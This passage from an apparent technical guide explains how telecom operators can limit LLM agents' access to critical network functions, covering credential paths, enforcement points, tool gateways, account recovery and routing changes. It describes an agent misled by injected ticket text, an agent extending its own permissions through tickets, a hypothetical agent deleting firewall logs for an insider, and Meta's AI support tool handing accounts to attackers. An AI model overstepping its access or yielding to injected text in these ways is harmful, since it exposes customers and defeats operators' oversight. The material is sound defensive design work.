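| Lawful interception | Few | Never, once a target's name leaks | Both | No | No access |
| Billing records | Many | Days | Personal data | No | Filtered reading (daily totals) |
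| Antenna tilt | One local area | Minutes | None | No | Limited execution (set range) |
| Alarm triage | Many, if staff miss a real alarm | Minutes | None | Some, in log messages | Proposal only (original alarms stay visible) |
| Ticket summaries | One customer | Minutes | Personal data | Yes | Filtered reading (names and numbers removed) |

Billing records get stricter isolation than DNS, even though a DNS failure would do far more damage to the network. This is because an approver can stop a bad DNS change but can't stop a leak of billing data.

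The antenna rating holds only when an agent changes a small number of cells. An agent that tilted 5,000 antennas in one night could disrupt a whole region even if each change was within the permitted range. Its limits should therefore include the number of cells it may change per hour. This limit applies NICC's point about lower order elements.

The method is deliberately strict about personal data, so an agent cannot draft a correction to a customer's record, even though this could be useful in customer service. An operator can make an exception for this, provided it records what the agent may see and why.

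A record can be short. The one for BGP policy might read: "Fault-diagnosis agent, proposal only. A wrong filter could affect every customer, and some of the input comes from outsiders. Owner: head of core routing. Next review: June 2027." The regulations require a written assessment of overall risk at least every 12 months, so an annual review fits. The operator should review the level sooner if the agent gains a tool or data source, or if the function changes. A better model alone doesn't justify raising the level, because none of the four ratings depends on the model's quality.

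### Finding hidden dependencies

The most common mistake is probably to list the functions that are obviously important and miss the ones they depend on. In the AWS outage of October 2025, the database service became unreachable because its DNS address record was blank. An operator that protected its databases but let an agent edit DNS would be open to the same kind of failure.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives an example of how to trace such dependencies. If a critical network function runs as a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others, the software that creates the virtual machine is also critical. So are the physical servers and the orchestrator that assigns workloads to them. The orchestrator also counts as an oversight function.

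An operator can apply the same reasoning to any function by asking what it needs in order to start, to keep running, to be checked and to be restored, and then asking the same about each answer. For the subscriber database, the trace might go like this:

- **DNS:** Other core functions look up the database by name, so a wrong record makes it unreachable even though it is working.
- **Time:** Encrypted connections rely on certificates with start and expiry dates. If the clocks are badly wrong, valid certificates fail. Engineers also need synchronised clocks to put log entries from different machines in order.
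- **Software build systems:** These produce the database's next version. An agent that can alter the build can change the database without ever logging in to it.
- **Telemetry:** After an update, automatic checks look at measurements such as the number of failed logins. If an agent can alter or suppress those measurements, a harmful change can pass the checks.
- **Backups:** The operator needs them if an update corrupts the data. An agent that can delete both the database and its backups can turn an outage into a permanent loss.

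Each dependency gets the same ratings for reach and reversal as the database, unless the database can run without it long enough to allow a repair. Each dependency is rated separately for data and outsiders' text. For example, time servers hold no personal data, so an agent may read their status, but it should only propose changes to them. Agents should also be unable to alter the telemetry used to check their work or delete the backups needed to undo it.

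Tracing also reveals circular dependencies. The department advises against running an orchestrator on the same virtual machines it manages, because if they failed, the tool needed to repair them could fail too. It also wants providers that use cloud services to know what would happen if their cloud environment lost contact with the software that manages it.

The trace should include test systems with a connection to the live network. An operator may be tempted to try out a new agent on such a system, assuming that nothing there matters. A 2021 breach at T-Mobile exposed the personal data of nearly 50 million customers. According to the department, it may have begun with test equipment that was attached to the operational network and exposed to the internet. The UK government cites breaches at Microsoft and Cloudflare in 2024 as further evidence that test environments get too little protection.

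### Borderline cases

Practitioners are likely to disagree about whether an agent may read router configurations. The case for access is strong because many faults come from configuration errors, which an agent can't find without seeing the settings. But configurations often contain passwords or keys, and the rating method would then allow no access. Configurations also show how the network fits together, and the Code treats network maps as sensitive.

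Read-only access to the router itself does not solve this. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns that equipment commonly trusts its management interface, so someone with read-only access may fairly easily gain the ability to make changes. It recommends using administrative tools to extract the necessary data and store it away from the management plane.

Under filtered reading, an agent could see a copy of a router's configuration with the secrets removed. People disagree about whether the filter can be trusted. It could miss a secret because manufacturers use different formats, or because an engineer typed a password into a comment field. A filter that passes only approved fields is safer than one that looks for known secrets, but it may remove a line that explains a fault. For most operators the safer filter is still the better choice, with an engineer looking up anything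 the agent can't see. An operator that can't build a reliable filter for a particular make of router should give the agent no access to those configurations.

NICC suggests that a vulnerability scanner that installs patches automatically is more likely to be an oversight function, while one that only raises tickets might be neither critical nor an oversight function. This matches the difference between limited execution and proposal only. But NICC also considers the privileges of the accounts the scanner uses. If an agent only raises tickets but holds an administrator login to every server, the operator should rate it by what the login allows.

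Engineers may also disagree about alarm triage. If an agent may only suggest priorities, staff still face thousands of alarms in a major outage, when they most need help. Letting the agent hide duplicates would leave them fewer alarms to read, but it might also hide an important one. A reasonable compromise is to have conventional software group exact duplicates by fixed rules and let the agent suggest an order for the rest. The agent would not be able to close or silence any alarms.

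## Removing the agent's access: identities, credentials and network paths

An access level holds only if the operator closes every route by which an agent could exceed it. "No access" is the hardest level to enforce, because an agent with no login to a function may still reach it through a key in a log file, an engineer's account or another agent.

### Tracing the paths

An agent gets its access from five places. Several pose old problems that agents make worse, according to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

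- The agent has its own credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens it logs in with. The operator's identity system should list them all.
- It may be able to read other programs' credentials. People often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, text notes and logs, so a search for exposed keys has to cover everything the agent can read, including old logs.
- It may have the permissions of the person it acts for. An agent that runs under an engineer's account on the engineer's laptop can do whatever the engineer can.
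- It may call other agents, which have permissions of their own.
- Its machine has network connections. Firewall rules show which ones the operator intended, and connection attempts from that machine show which ones are open.

Together these form a graph, and an operator can search it. Suppose a ticket agent has no login to the subscriber database and no network connection to it. The operator looks for indirect routes and finds seven links:

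| Link | From | To | Why the link exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ticket agent | Diagnosis agent | The ticket agent may ask for a fault investigation |
| 2 | Diagnosis agent | Log store | It reads logs to find faults |
| 3 | Diagnosis agent | Script folder | It reads maintenance scripts |
| 4 | Log store | Provisioning key | A debugging message contains the key |
| 5 | Script folder | Provisioning key | An engineer saved the key in a script |
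| 6 | Provisioning key | Provisioning server | The server accepts the key from any company machine |
| 7 | Provisioning server | Subscriber database | The server creates and changes subscriber entries |

The search starts with only the ticket agent in the set. Each round adds everything one link away from the set, and the search stops when a round adds nothing. Round one adds the diagnosis agent, round two the log store and the script folder, round three the key, round four the server, and round five the database. The ticket agent can therefore reach the database in five steps, although nobody granted it that access.

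Cleaning the log removes link 4, but the route through the script folder stays open. Removing a single link works only if it lies on every route, and only links 1, 6 and 7 do. Link 7 has to stay because it is the provisioning server's job. Removing link 1 would stop the ticket agent but not the diagnosis agent, which reads log messages that outsiders can partly write. The best choice is to remove link 6 by having the server accept the key only from the order system that needs it. Both agents could still read the key but could not use it. The operator should also replace the key, since other people may have copied it.

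A call from one agent to another counts as a link in both directions, because the caller reads the text of the reply. Permission to edit a script or software build that another system runs also counts as a link.

### An identity of its own

Giving an agent an engineer's login is the quickest way to get it working. But the agent also gets permissions it doesn't need, as in the Kiro incident, and no one can tell from the logs whether the engineer or the agent made a change.

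The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend giving each agent a separate identity based on its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The operator keeps a register of agents and their roles, refuses any agent or key that isn't on it, and regularly compares the register with the agents that are running. Both ends of each connection authenticate each other.

When an agent acts for a person, the safe rule is to allow only actions that both are permitted to take. The agencies describe a hypothetical agent that installs patches and has write access to the whole file system. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. Under the safe rule, the agent would have refused to delete the logs because the insider wasn't permitted to delete them. In a chain of agents, the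 person and every agent in the chain must be permitted to take the action, so permissions can shrink along the chain but never grow.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects telecoms providers to give each user with privileged access a separate account and to prohibit sharing. Accounts that can change security-critical functions also need a second login factor, generated locally and independent of both the network and the administrator's workstation. This measure suits people better than agents, because anyone who takes over a program that holds both factors has both. An agent should therefore have no such account, and its changes should go through a system that a person or a fixed rule controls.

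### Short-lived credentials for named actions

Many agents start with a static API key, which works for anyone who has a copy and often gives access to every function of the API. The alternative is a token that expires after a few minutes and permits one named action on one system. If leaked at a random moment, a key valid for a year stays usable for six months on average, compared with five minutes for a ten-minute token. An extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key held by the agent's software, so a copied token is useless without that key.

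A short token lifetime protects against theft but not prompt injection, since a misled agent can use its own valid token within seconds. In that case, only the list of permitted actions limits the damage.

By 31 March 2027, UK providers should make all privileged access temporary and tie it to a ticket with a specific purpose. The access should end automatically when the ticket closes, and administrators should not be able to grant it to themselves. Some agents open and update tickets as part of their work, so where tickets unlock access, these agents can extend their own permissions. The tickets that authorise an agent should therefore come from a system it cannot write to.

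### Keeping secrets in a broker

Even a short-lived token can end up in the text the model reads, and from there in a log or a message to another agent. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the secrets itself. The agent asks for an action, such as restarting a component at a certain site. The broker checks the request, logs in with its own key, carries out the action and returns the result. An ordinary password vault is weaker because, after checking the agent, it hands over the key.

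Project Navi LLC, responding to a NIST consultation, proposed a design of this type for agents that develop software. The design separates an untrusted agent from a hardened broker and a privileged "runner", with each in its own container, a package that isolates a program but shares the host's operating system. There is no published evidence of how well it works. A UK telecoms provider would have to change the design, because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology tells providers never to treat containers as a security boundary.

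An attacker who takes over a broker gets every key it holds, so an operator should run separate brokers for, for example, radio equipment and core routers. Each broker also has to remove secrets from its replies, including error messages and configuration extracts.

### NIST and IETF work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued guidance on identity for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents, and took comments until 2 April 2026. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling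 basis, but a draft project description is still to come. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" on the page stands for superintelligence.)

In NIST's view, operators can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens with OAuth 2.0, a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and identify programs with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software its own credentials. DPoP is also a finished IETF standard.

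Work on chains of systems is less settled. NIST describes WIMSE, the IETF's effort to identify programs across several environments, as emerging. A specification called Transaction Tokens would pass the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents, so each step can narrow it. Until products support this widely, an operator should keep chains short and recheck permissions at every link.

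### The management network

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology warns against "browse-up" architectures, in which an administrator uses the same computer for email, web browsing and configuring the network. A malicious email can then lead to an attacker controlling the routers. An agent that reads customers' tickets and logs in to routers creates the same risk, because an attacker can plant text in a ticket instead of sending a malicious email.

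The remedy for administrators is a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer with no direct email access and only essential internet access. The revised Code of Practice adds measures for the network behind it. The last column is an interpretation, not part of the Code.

| Measure for UK providers | Deadline | Consequence for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that aren't needed for network management cannot reach the management plane | 31 March 2027 | Ticket and customer-service agents stay outside |
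| Privileged users work through a central management or deployment system, except when connectivity fails | 31 March 2027 | No direct router login |
| Managed devices cannot communicate with each other over the management plane | 31 March 2027 | Control of one router doesn't open a route to the next |
| Network oversight functions have an isolated management plane, and only privileged access workstations can reach the systems that manage them | 31 March 2027 | An agent for ordinary equipment has no route to login servers or orchestrators |
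| Administrative systems make changes on administrators' behalf, and direct privileged access to other security critical functions raises an alert | 31 March 2028 | An agent can send requests to the same systems, at a lower access level |

Providers may suspend security requirements during an emergency if they record the suspension and clean up afterwards. They also keep "break-glass" accounts for emergencies, and only the responsible people may obtain the credentials. An operator should keep agents away from these accounts entirely, because staff are most tempted to give an agent more access during an outage, when they have the least time to check what it does.

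If the model runs in a supplier's cloud, an agent inside the management network needs a connection from that network to the internet. It is better to keep the agent outside and let its requests in through an enforcement point.

The agent should be able to connect only to a short list of destinations, typically the model, the enforcement point and a few data sources. All other outbound connections should be blocked, including general web access and name lookups for unapproved addresses. This also closes paths the operator failed to find, because an agent can do little with a leaked key if it can't connect to the system the key opens.

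### What the enforcement point checks

The enforcement point receives a structured request. A radio-tuning agent might ask to set the tilt of one antenna, cell 4127, to 5 degrees, and give a ticket number. The enforcement point then checks that:

1. the credential is valid and belongs to this agent;
2. "set tilt" is on the agent's list of actions;
3. cell 4127 is in the agent's area;
4. 5 degrees is within the permitted range;
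5. the agent hasn't reached its limit of changes for the hour;
6. the ticket is open and covers this work, according to the ticket system.

It forwards the request only if all six checks succeed. If the request is malformed or the ticket system doesn't respond, it refuses.

The model may add an explanation, for example that emergency calls are failing and the hourly limit should not apply. The enforcement point can store this for engineers to read, but the explanation must not affect the decision, even if it is true. Otherwise, anyone who can write to a log or ticket that the model reads could get a limit lifted with a persuasive sentence. When an emergency justifies a higher limit, a person should change it in the enforcement point's settings, which the agent cannot reach.

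The checks have to run on every request. The six agencies give the hypothetical example of a support system that authorises its agent only once, at start-up. An attacker later compromises a scheduling component, and the old authorisation still gives access to account-management functions. Weak separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

An enforcement point should be small, ideally a few thousand lines of code that two engineers can read in full, because each extra feature adds code that can fail. It should run separately from the agent so that the agent can't alter it. If the enforcement point fails, agents lose their access while engineers keep theirs, which is usually the right outcome.

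### NETCONF rules, router commands and tool gateways

Some of the equipment operators already have can enforce access limits. Software uses the NETCONF protocol to read and change a router's configuration, which is represented as a tree of structured data. NETCONF's access control model, defined in RFC 8341, lets an operator write rules for groups of users. Each rule permits or denies reading, creating, updating or deleting a branch of the tree, or running a particular operation. The router applies the first rule that matches.

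If no rule matches, the standard's defaults block changes but allow reading, except for items the data model marks as sensitive. An operator that adds an agent without a read rule may therefore let it read most of the configuration.

RFC 8341 cannot limit which values a user sets or how often the user changes them. For example, it can allow an agent to change the maximum number of routes a router accepts from a neighbour, but it cannot keep that number between 100 and 200 or allow only three changes a day. It also applies the same data rules to draft and live configurations, so an operator who wants the agent to edit only drafts has to deny it the "commit" operation and turn off direct editing of the live configuration. Even then, several users may share one draft area, and an engineer who commits a change could also commit the agent's draft.

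Per-command authorisation covers engineers and programs that type commands. The router sends each command to a central server, commonly over a protocol called TACACS+, and the server checks it against the user's list and allows or rejects it. The server checks only the text of the command, and one command that loads a file can change thousands of settings. On many routers, "shutdown" can turn off a single customer's port or the connection to another network, depending on what the user typed before it, and the server may not have those earlier lines. The operator also needs to decide what happens when the server is unreachable, since some routers then fall back to local rules that allow more.

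Gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, work closer to the agent. An MCP server offers tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. A gateway between the agent and the server can hide some tools, check the name and inputs of each call, add the credential and keep a log. It can also rewrite tool descriptions in a neutral style. This helps because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

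A gateway can't determine what a tool does. A server may label a tool read-only, but under MCP this label is only a hint. If a tool called "run_command" accepts any text, permission to call it covers every command the tool's account can run. Tools for agents should therefore be narrow, such as "get alarms for one site". The gateway also can't check calls that bypass it, so it needs to be the agent's only network route to the tools.

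None of the three mechanisms can enforce a rule such as "at most 20 cells an hour, under an open ticket" unless the operator adds software that counts the changes and looks up the ticket.

### Proving that a small component works

Since every request depends on this software, a defect in it could undo the whole separation. Formal verification offers more assurance than testing because it proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. It used to take too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

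Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and had to patch some of them before the proofs could succeed.

An operator can have an LLM write the enforcement code and its proof, then use conventional software to check the proof. It matters little that an LLM wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker, itself a small, verified program, rejects any invalid proof, however convincing it looks.

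The proofs apply to 239 small programs that testers use to feed unusual inputs to the 123 libraries, not to the libraries as a whole, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that these programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. The programs also do only one thing at a time, whereas an enforcement point may handle many requests at once.

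Not crashing is also a much weaker property than making the right decision, since an enforcement point that approved every request could pass the same test. An operator would want a proof that, for every request *r*, if the software forwards *r*, then the policy permits *r*. Even then, someone has to write the policy correctly, and no proof can show that 5 degrees is a safe tilt. The result is still good evidence that proofs about small security components have become practical, particularly for code that reads incoming requests, where memory errors are a common danger.

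### How strong the separation should be

Operators can separate an agent from a protected function in five main ways, which they usually combine.

| Separation | What it stops | What it doesn't stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | Requests the rules forbid | Errors in the rules, and stolen credentials with wider permissions | Staff time to keep the rules current |
| Separate processes, including containers | Ordinary interference between programs | An attack through the operating system they share | Little extra hardware |
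| Virtual machines | Most attacks through the agent's operating system | Flaws in the hypervisor, and permitted network traffic | More memory and more systems to patch |
| Separate networks | Connections nobody has allowed | Harmful requests through a permitted gateway | Duplicate services, extra workstations and slower work |
| One-way links | Any command sent back to the protected side | Leaks in the permitted direction | Special hardware, and no replies or remote repair |

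The biggest step in the table is probably from containers to virtual machines. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology advises providers to assume that an attacker inside one container can take over the host and every other container on it. Providers should separate systems of different trust levels with physical hardware or with a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, installed directly on the hardware. The hypervisor no longer provides this protection if it gives a virtual machine direct access to the hardware for speed. Containers are still suitable for programs that the operator trusts equally.

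A one-way link is the strongest barrier against unwanted changes, because the hardware can send data in only one direction. It suits an agent that reads alarms from a protected network and never acts on that network. It does not protect secrets in the data it carries, so the operator still has to filter the data first. The receiver cannot request missing data again, so the sender has to repeat messages or add error correction.

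For an agent that needs to propose changes or carry out a few of them, a sensible minimum is a virtual machine on a separate network segment, whose only route to operational systems is through the enforcement point. This costs far less than a complete second network and blocks direct connections to systems the path search missed.

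## Protecting authentication and account recovery

An LLM agent may collect a request for a new password or SIM, but a separate identity service should verify who is asking and determine where to send the proof of identity. This service is ordinary software that holds the customer's contact details and is the enforcement point for logins and account recovery.

The rule exists because account recovery replaces the normal login. Anyone who completes it gets the account, however strong the old password was. The person asking can't log in yet, so the agent is reading text from a stranger who may want someone else's account. If the model decides whether a request is genuine, an attacker can take over an account with a convincing enough story.

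### The Instagram account takeovers

Instagram users who cannot get into their accounts can ask Meta's AI-assisted tool, High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. In spring 2026, the tool sent such links to addresses that were not on file for the accounts. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general, whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires further proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

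Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to a Maine filing reported by Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. According to the filing, the abuse ran from about 17 April to early June. Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, after six weeks of takeovers averaging roughly 450 accounts a day. The company told Nebraska that it disabled the tool that day, but Whittaker notes reports of takeovers in the following days.

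The exact number of victims is uncertain. Meta describes its count of 37 people in Nebraska as an upper bound because some may have reset their own passwords. According to internal documents described by Isaac and Tan (2026) in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, about 34,000 accounts were affected. Intruders got into 20,000 of these and changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

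The intruders posted political messages from the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and from the account of a senior US Space Force official. They could also access private messages, birth dates and contact details in the accounts they entered, though Meta says it doesn't know what they looked at. Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity before logging in again.

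### Whether this was an AI failure

Meta says that the AI tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from comparing the address in the request with the address on the account. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the case hardly counts as prompt injection and blames the decision to let a support bot complete a takeover in one exchange. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* similarly concludes that the AI did what it was asked, but "for the wrong person".

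Meta's explanation is plausible, although outsiders have not seen the code. A plain web form connected to the same faulty code would have sent the same links. But the explanation covers only the bug, not Meta's decision to let a chat pass an address typed by an unidentified person to the system that sends reset links. Only one comparison then prevented a stranger from taking over the account. As in the Kiro incident at Amazon, the agent had too much authority and an ordinary control was missing.

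The Next Web argues that security in such systems depends on whether the agent can verify who is asking. It would be safer to design the system so that the agent never has to verify identity.

Meta plans to repair the address check before relaunching the tool. A stronger remedy is to remove the address from the request. The agent would ask for a reset, and the identity service would send the link to a contact already on file. Programmers could still introduce other bugs, but they could not forget to compare two addresses, because there would be only one. Customers who have lost access to their old email account would need a different procedure, with stronger proof of identity and a waiting period.

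This design also lets the operator easily monitor the number of reset links sent to addresses not on file, which should always be zero. A daily database query for such links could have revealed the Instagram problem in April.

Two-factor authentication limited the damage because it did not depend on the faulty check. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have protected an account. An agent that helps with a forgotten password should therefore be unable to turn off the second factor.

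### A replacement SIM, step by step

Replacing a SIM is account recovery for a phone number. Many banks and websites text login codes to that number, so a fraudster who persuades an operator to move the number to a new SIM can receive the codes. The operator's mistake then affects every company that relies on the number.

Suppose a customer of the imaginary mobile operator opens a support chat on Monday and writes that they left their phone on a train. A text to the phone would prove nothing, since whoever found it may be able to read the message. The request then goes through seven steps:

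1. The agent recognises a request for a replacement SIM and asks the identity service to open a case. The service shows the customer its own form, outside the chat, and the customer enters the phone number there.
2. The identity service finds the account and applies fixed risk rules. It sends high-risk accounts to a trained person. These might include public figures, past targets of fraud and customers who have asked for extra protection. This customer's account is an ordinary one.
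3. The service looks at when the contact details last changed. The customer's email address changed on Friday, and the operator's rule is to wait 48 hours after a request if any contact detail has changed in the past 14 days. The service writes to both the old and the new address, and a reply from either one can stop the process.
4. By Wednesday nobody has objected. The service chooses a contact on file, ruling out the lost phone, and sends a one-time code to the email address.
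5. The customer types the code into the service's form. The service checks it, records the result and tells the agent only "pass" or "fail".
6. The agent sends the case number to the order system. The order system asks the identity service directly whether the case has passed, then posts a SIM to the address on file.
7. When the customer activates the SIM, the provisioning system moves the number to it. The identity service notifies every contact on file.

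If a fraudster has changed the account's email address, the waiting period gives the real owner 48 hours to see the warning in the old mailbox. The 14 days and 48 hours are illustrative, and an operator would set them from its own fraud records.

| Step | Component that decides | What the model may never supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open the case | Identity service | The phone number or account number |
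| Rate the risk | Identity service; a trained person takes over high-risk cases | A risk rating or a reason for an exemption |
| Set the delay | Identity service | A shorter delay or a waiver |
| Send the code | Identity service | An email address, phone number or choice of contact |
| Check the code | Identity service | The code or the result |
| Order the SIM | Order system, after asking the identity service | The delivery address or a statement that the customer passed |
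| Move the number | Provisioning system | The serial number of the new SIM |

The model may supply the type of request, the customer's preferred language, the case number and a note for staff. The order system should accept a case number only from the chat that opened the case. The note must not influence any of the decisions in the table.

The agent gets "pass" or "fail" so that it can continue the conversation, and no other system should treat the agent's report of the result as proof. It doesn't receive the reason for a failure because it might reveal it to a fraudster, who could use it to improve the next attempt. Like an agent's own credentials, the one-time code stays out of the chat so that it can't end up in a log.

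If someone completely misleads this agent, it can open a case the customer never wanted, and the customer gets an unexpected message. A limit of, say, three cases per account per day would keep these messages from becoming harassment.

The agent can only propose SIM orders. Conventional software has the authority to commit them, so no employee has to approve the ordinary ones. This removes much of the burden of separation in customer service. The remaining burden falls on honest customers who recently changed their details and now wait two days for a SIM. A shop that checks identity documents could serve them sooner, provided its staff follow the same rules about recent changes.

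The customer may also want the operator to block the lost SIM immediately. The identity service could allow this on weaker evidence, since the operator can undo a mistaken block in minutes. The identity service should still make the decision itself, because a malicious request could cut off someone's phone when they need it.

### Human help desks

Fraudsters deceived support staff long before companies had chatbots. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human employees and just as easy to trick. If he is right, replacing the bot with a call centre would not have solved the underlying problem.

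No published figures seem to compare how often people and models give an account to the wrong person. The Instagram numbers don't provide an error rate, because Meta has not said how many attempts failed or how many genuine owners used the tool.

Using a model that is harder to deceive than call-centre staff could still result in more stolen accounts, because a fraudster can attempt far more chats than phone calls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster deceives a person in one call out of 50 and a model in one chat out of 1,000. The fraudster can make 20 phone calls a day and steal an average of 0.4 accounts. With software, the fraudster can hold 5,000 chats a day and steal an average of five accounts, more than 12 times as many, even though each chat is 20 times less likely to succeed. To keep losses no higher than the call centre's, the operator would have to limit the fraudster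 to 400 chats a day.

This calculation also treats each attempt as independent, which makes the model look safer than it is. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts a support worker who wrongly approves one request with an automated system that repeats the error around the clock. Staff can also warn each other about a suspicious caller. However, an automated system is quicker to correct, because a company can switch off a faulty tool in a day, while retraining thousands of employees takes months.

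Besides not tiring, a model cannot take bribes, leaves a complete transcript, and can serve customers who would otherwise wait. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its AI support agents had raised the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. This benefit matters because turning away a genuine owner is also a serious error, but the figure comes from Meta and doesn't show how many impostors also succeeded. After the takeovers, Meta paused one experiment with a forgotten-password chat and left its other AI support products running.

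To compare its staff and its model fairly, an operator would give both the same mixture of genuine and fraudulent requests, then count the fraudulent requests each approves and the genuine ones each rejects. It would also need to estimate how many attempts a fraudster could make against each.

With an identity service in place, it matters much less whether an employee or a model handles ordinary requests, because neither can choose where the code goes. The choice matters most for customers who have lost their phone, email account and documents at once, because no fixed rule can identify them and the decision requires judgement. A trained person is the better choice for now, mainly because a fraudster can't try the same story on that person thousands of times a day. The person can also ask the customer to come to a shop. A colleague should confirm the decision before any contact detail changes,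 and both should treat the model's summary of the chat as the customer's unverified claims.

### Subscriber keys and staff logins

An agent can help with the conversation that account recovery involves, but it has no role in handling the secret keys that the network shares with its SIM cards. To find out why a phone can't join the network, an agent needs the error code, the time and the number of other phones with the same problem, all of which filtered reading can supply. If the key in the subscriber database doesn't match the one on the SIM, the usual repair is a new SIM, and a provisioning system loads the new SIM's key from an encrypted file from the manufacturer. Neither engineers nor an agent assisting them ever needs to read or type a key during this work.

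The same is true of staff logins. The company's personnel records show who has joined, left or changed jobs, and conventional software can create and close accounts from them. An agent that could reset an engineer's password or add an administrator would indirectly have all of that person's permissions, and could bypass every other access level the operator had set.

If an engineer can't log in during an outage at night, the agent can explain the emergency procedure and open a ticket. Two authorised people should then confirm the engineer's identity using contact details from the staff directory and restore the login themselves. Staff recovery needs more caution than customer recovery because one engineer's login may give access to thousands of devices.

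### The cost of losing authentication data at SK Telecom

The 2025 breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, gives some idea of what is at stake, although AI did not cause it. The intruders entered the company's network in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the regulator attributed the breach to basic security failings.

On 18 April 2025, attackers copied information about some 23 million users from SK Telecom's subscriber database. The data included phone numbers, subscriber identification numbers and SIM authentication keys, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Plenary Session Held on the 27th to Announce Investigation Results* (2025). U.S. Forces Korea warned its personnel that criminals could use the data to clone SIMs, take over phone numbers and intercept login codes. Replacing a key generally requires replacing the SIM, so SK Telecom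 offered affected customers free replacements.

The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), fined SK Telecom a record 134.8 billion won, about $97 million at the time and roughly 3% of one quarter's revenue. The other costs were larger. TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach* reports that by early July 2025 the company had lost more than 800,000 mobile customers to rivals and committed $514 million to a programme to regain trust. It also had to let customers leave without termination fees until the end of the year.

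SK Telecom's bill could still grow. A consumer agency's arbitration recommended paying each customer 100,000 won, which would have totaled about 2.3 trillion won ($1.6 billion). The company rejected the recommendation (Nam, 2026, *SK Telecom rejects arbitration recommending W100,000 compensation per customer*), leaving customers to sue separately. In January 2026 it also went to court to overturn the fine (The Korea Times, 2026, *SK Telecom files lawsuit to revoke record $91 mil. fine*).

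These sums cover the whole incident, and the share attributable to the keys is unknown. Some of the anger was about SK Telecom's conduct. The PIPC found that in February 2022, more than three years before the data was stolen, the company had confirmed an intrusion into the subscriber database server but failed to investigate it properly. The company was also late in telling customers.

The technical findings apply directly to LLM agents. SK Telecom ran its internet-facing, management, core and internal systems as a single network. One management server had an unnecessary connection to the subscriber database, which the intruders used. An LLM agent running on that server would have had the same route to the keys, regardless of its instructions. A search of the paths between systems, like the one for the ticket agent, would have found the connection, and the operator could have removed it.

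CyberInsider reports that programs could query the database without authenticating and that it held more than 26 million unencrypted keys. SK Telecom's rivals had encrypted their keys for years, LG Uplus since 2011 and KT since 2014. Encryption would have made a copied database much less useful to the intruders, unless they also obtained the means to decrypt it. An operator with similar gaps should close them before it connects any agent to the management network, because denying an agent login credentials does little to protect a database that can be queried without them.

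## Protecting routing: the agent proposes and another system commits

A bad route does harm only once a router applies it, so an LLM agent can draft routing changes as long as other software and people control whether a draft goes live.

### From draft to live configuration

The August 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Nokia Bell Labs led, builds its architecture around this point. A change passes through seven stages:

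1. Proposal: the agent collects logs, tickets and network maps and drafts a change in a structured form.
2. Validation: conventional software checks the draft's format, its compliance with policy and its likely effect on traffic.
3. Authorisation: a person or an established approval process decides whether the draft may proceed.
4. Staged application: an existing controller or management system applies the change, to a small part of the network first where possible.
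5. Monitoring: software compares the result with what the proposal predicted.
6. Rollback: the system restores the old configuration if the result is unacceptable.
7. Record: the operator keeps the request, the evidence, the decisions and the outcome together.

A draft that fails validation goes back to the agent with the reasons. The agent can try again as often as necessary, since its failed attempts never reach a router.

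The survey sets four requirements for operators. They must keep drafting changes separate from the authority to commit them. Agents must write proposals in a form that software can check. The system that applies changes must be able to introduce them gradually, watch the results and recover. The records must link each request to its inputs, checks, actions and outcome. The process should also fail safely when measurements are missing, a tool is down or the request is ambiguous.

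Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving LLM agents direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. Nokia has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the kind of controllers that keep control in this architecture. But tests by university researchers point to the same conclusion.

### An export policy with a missing line

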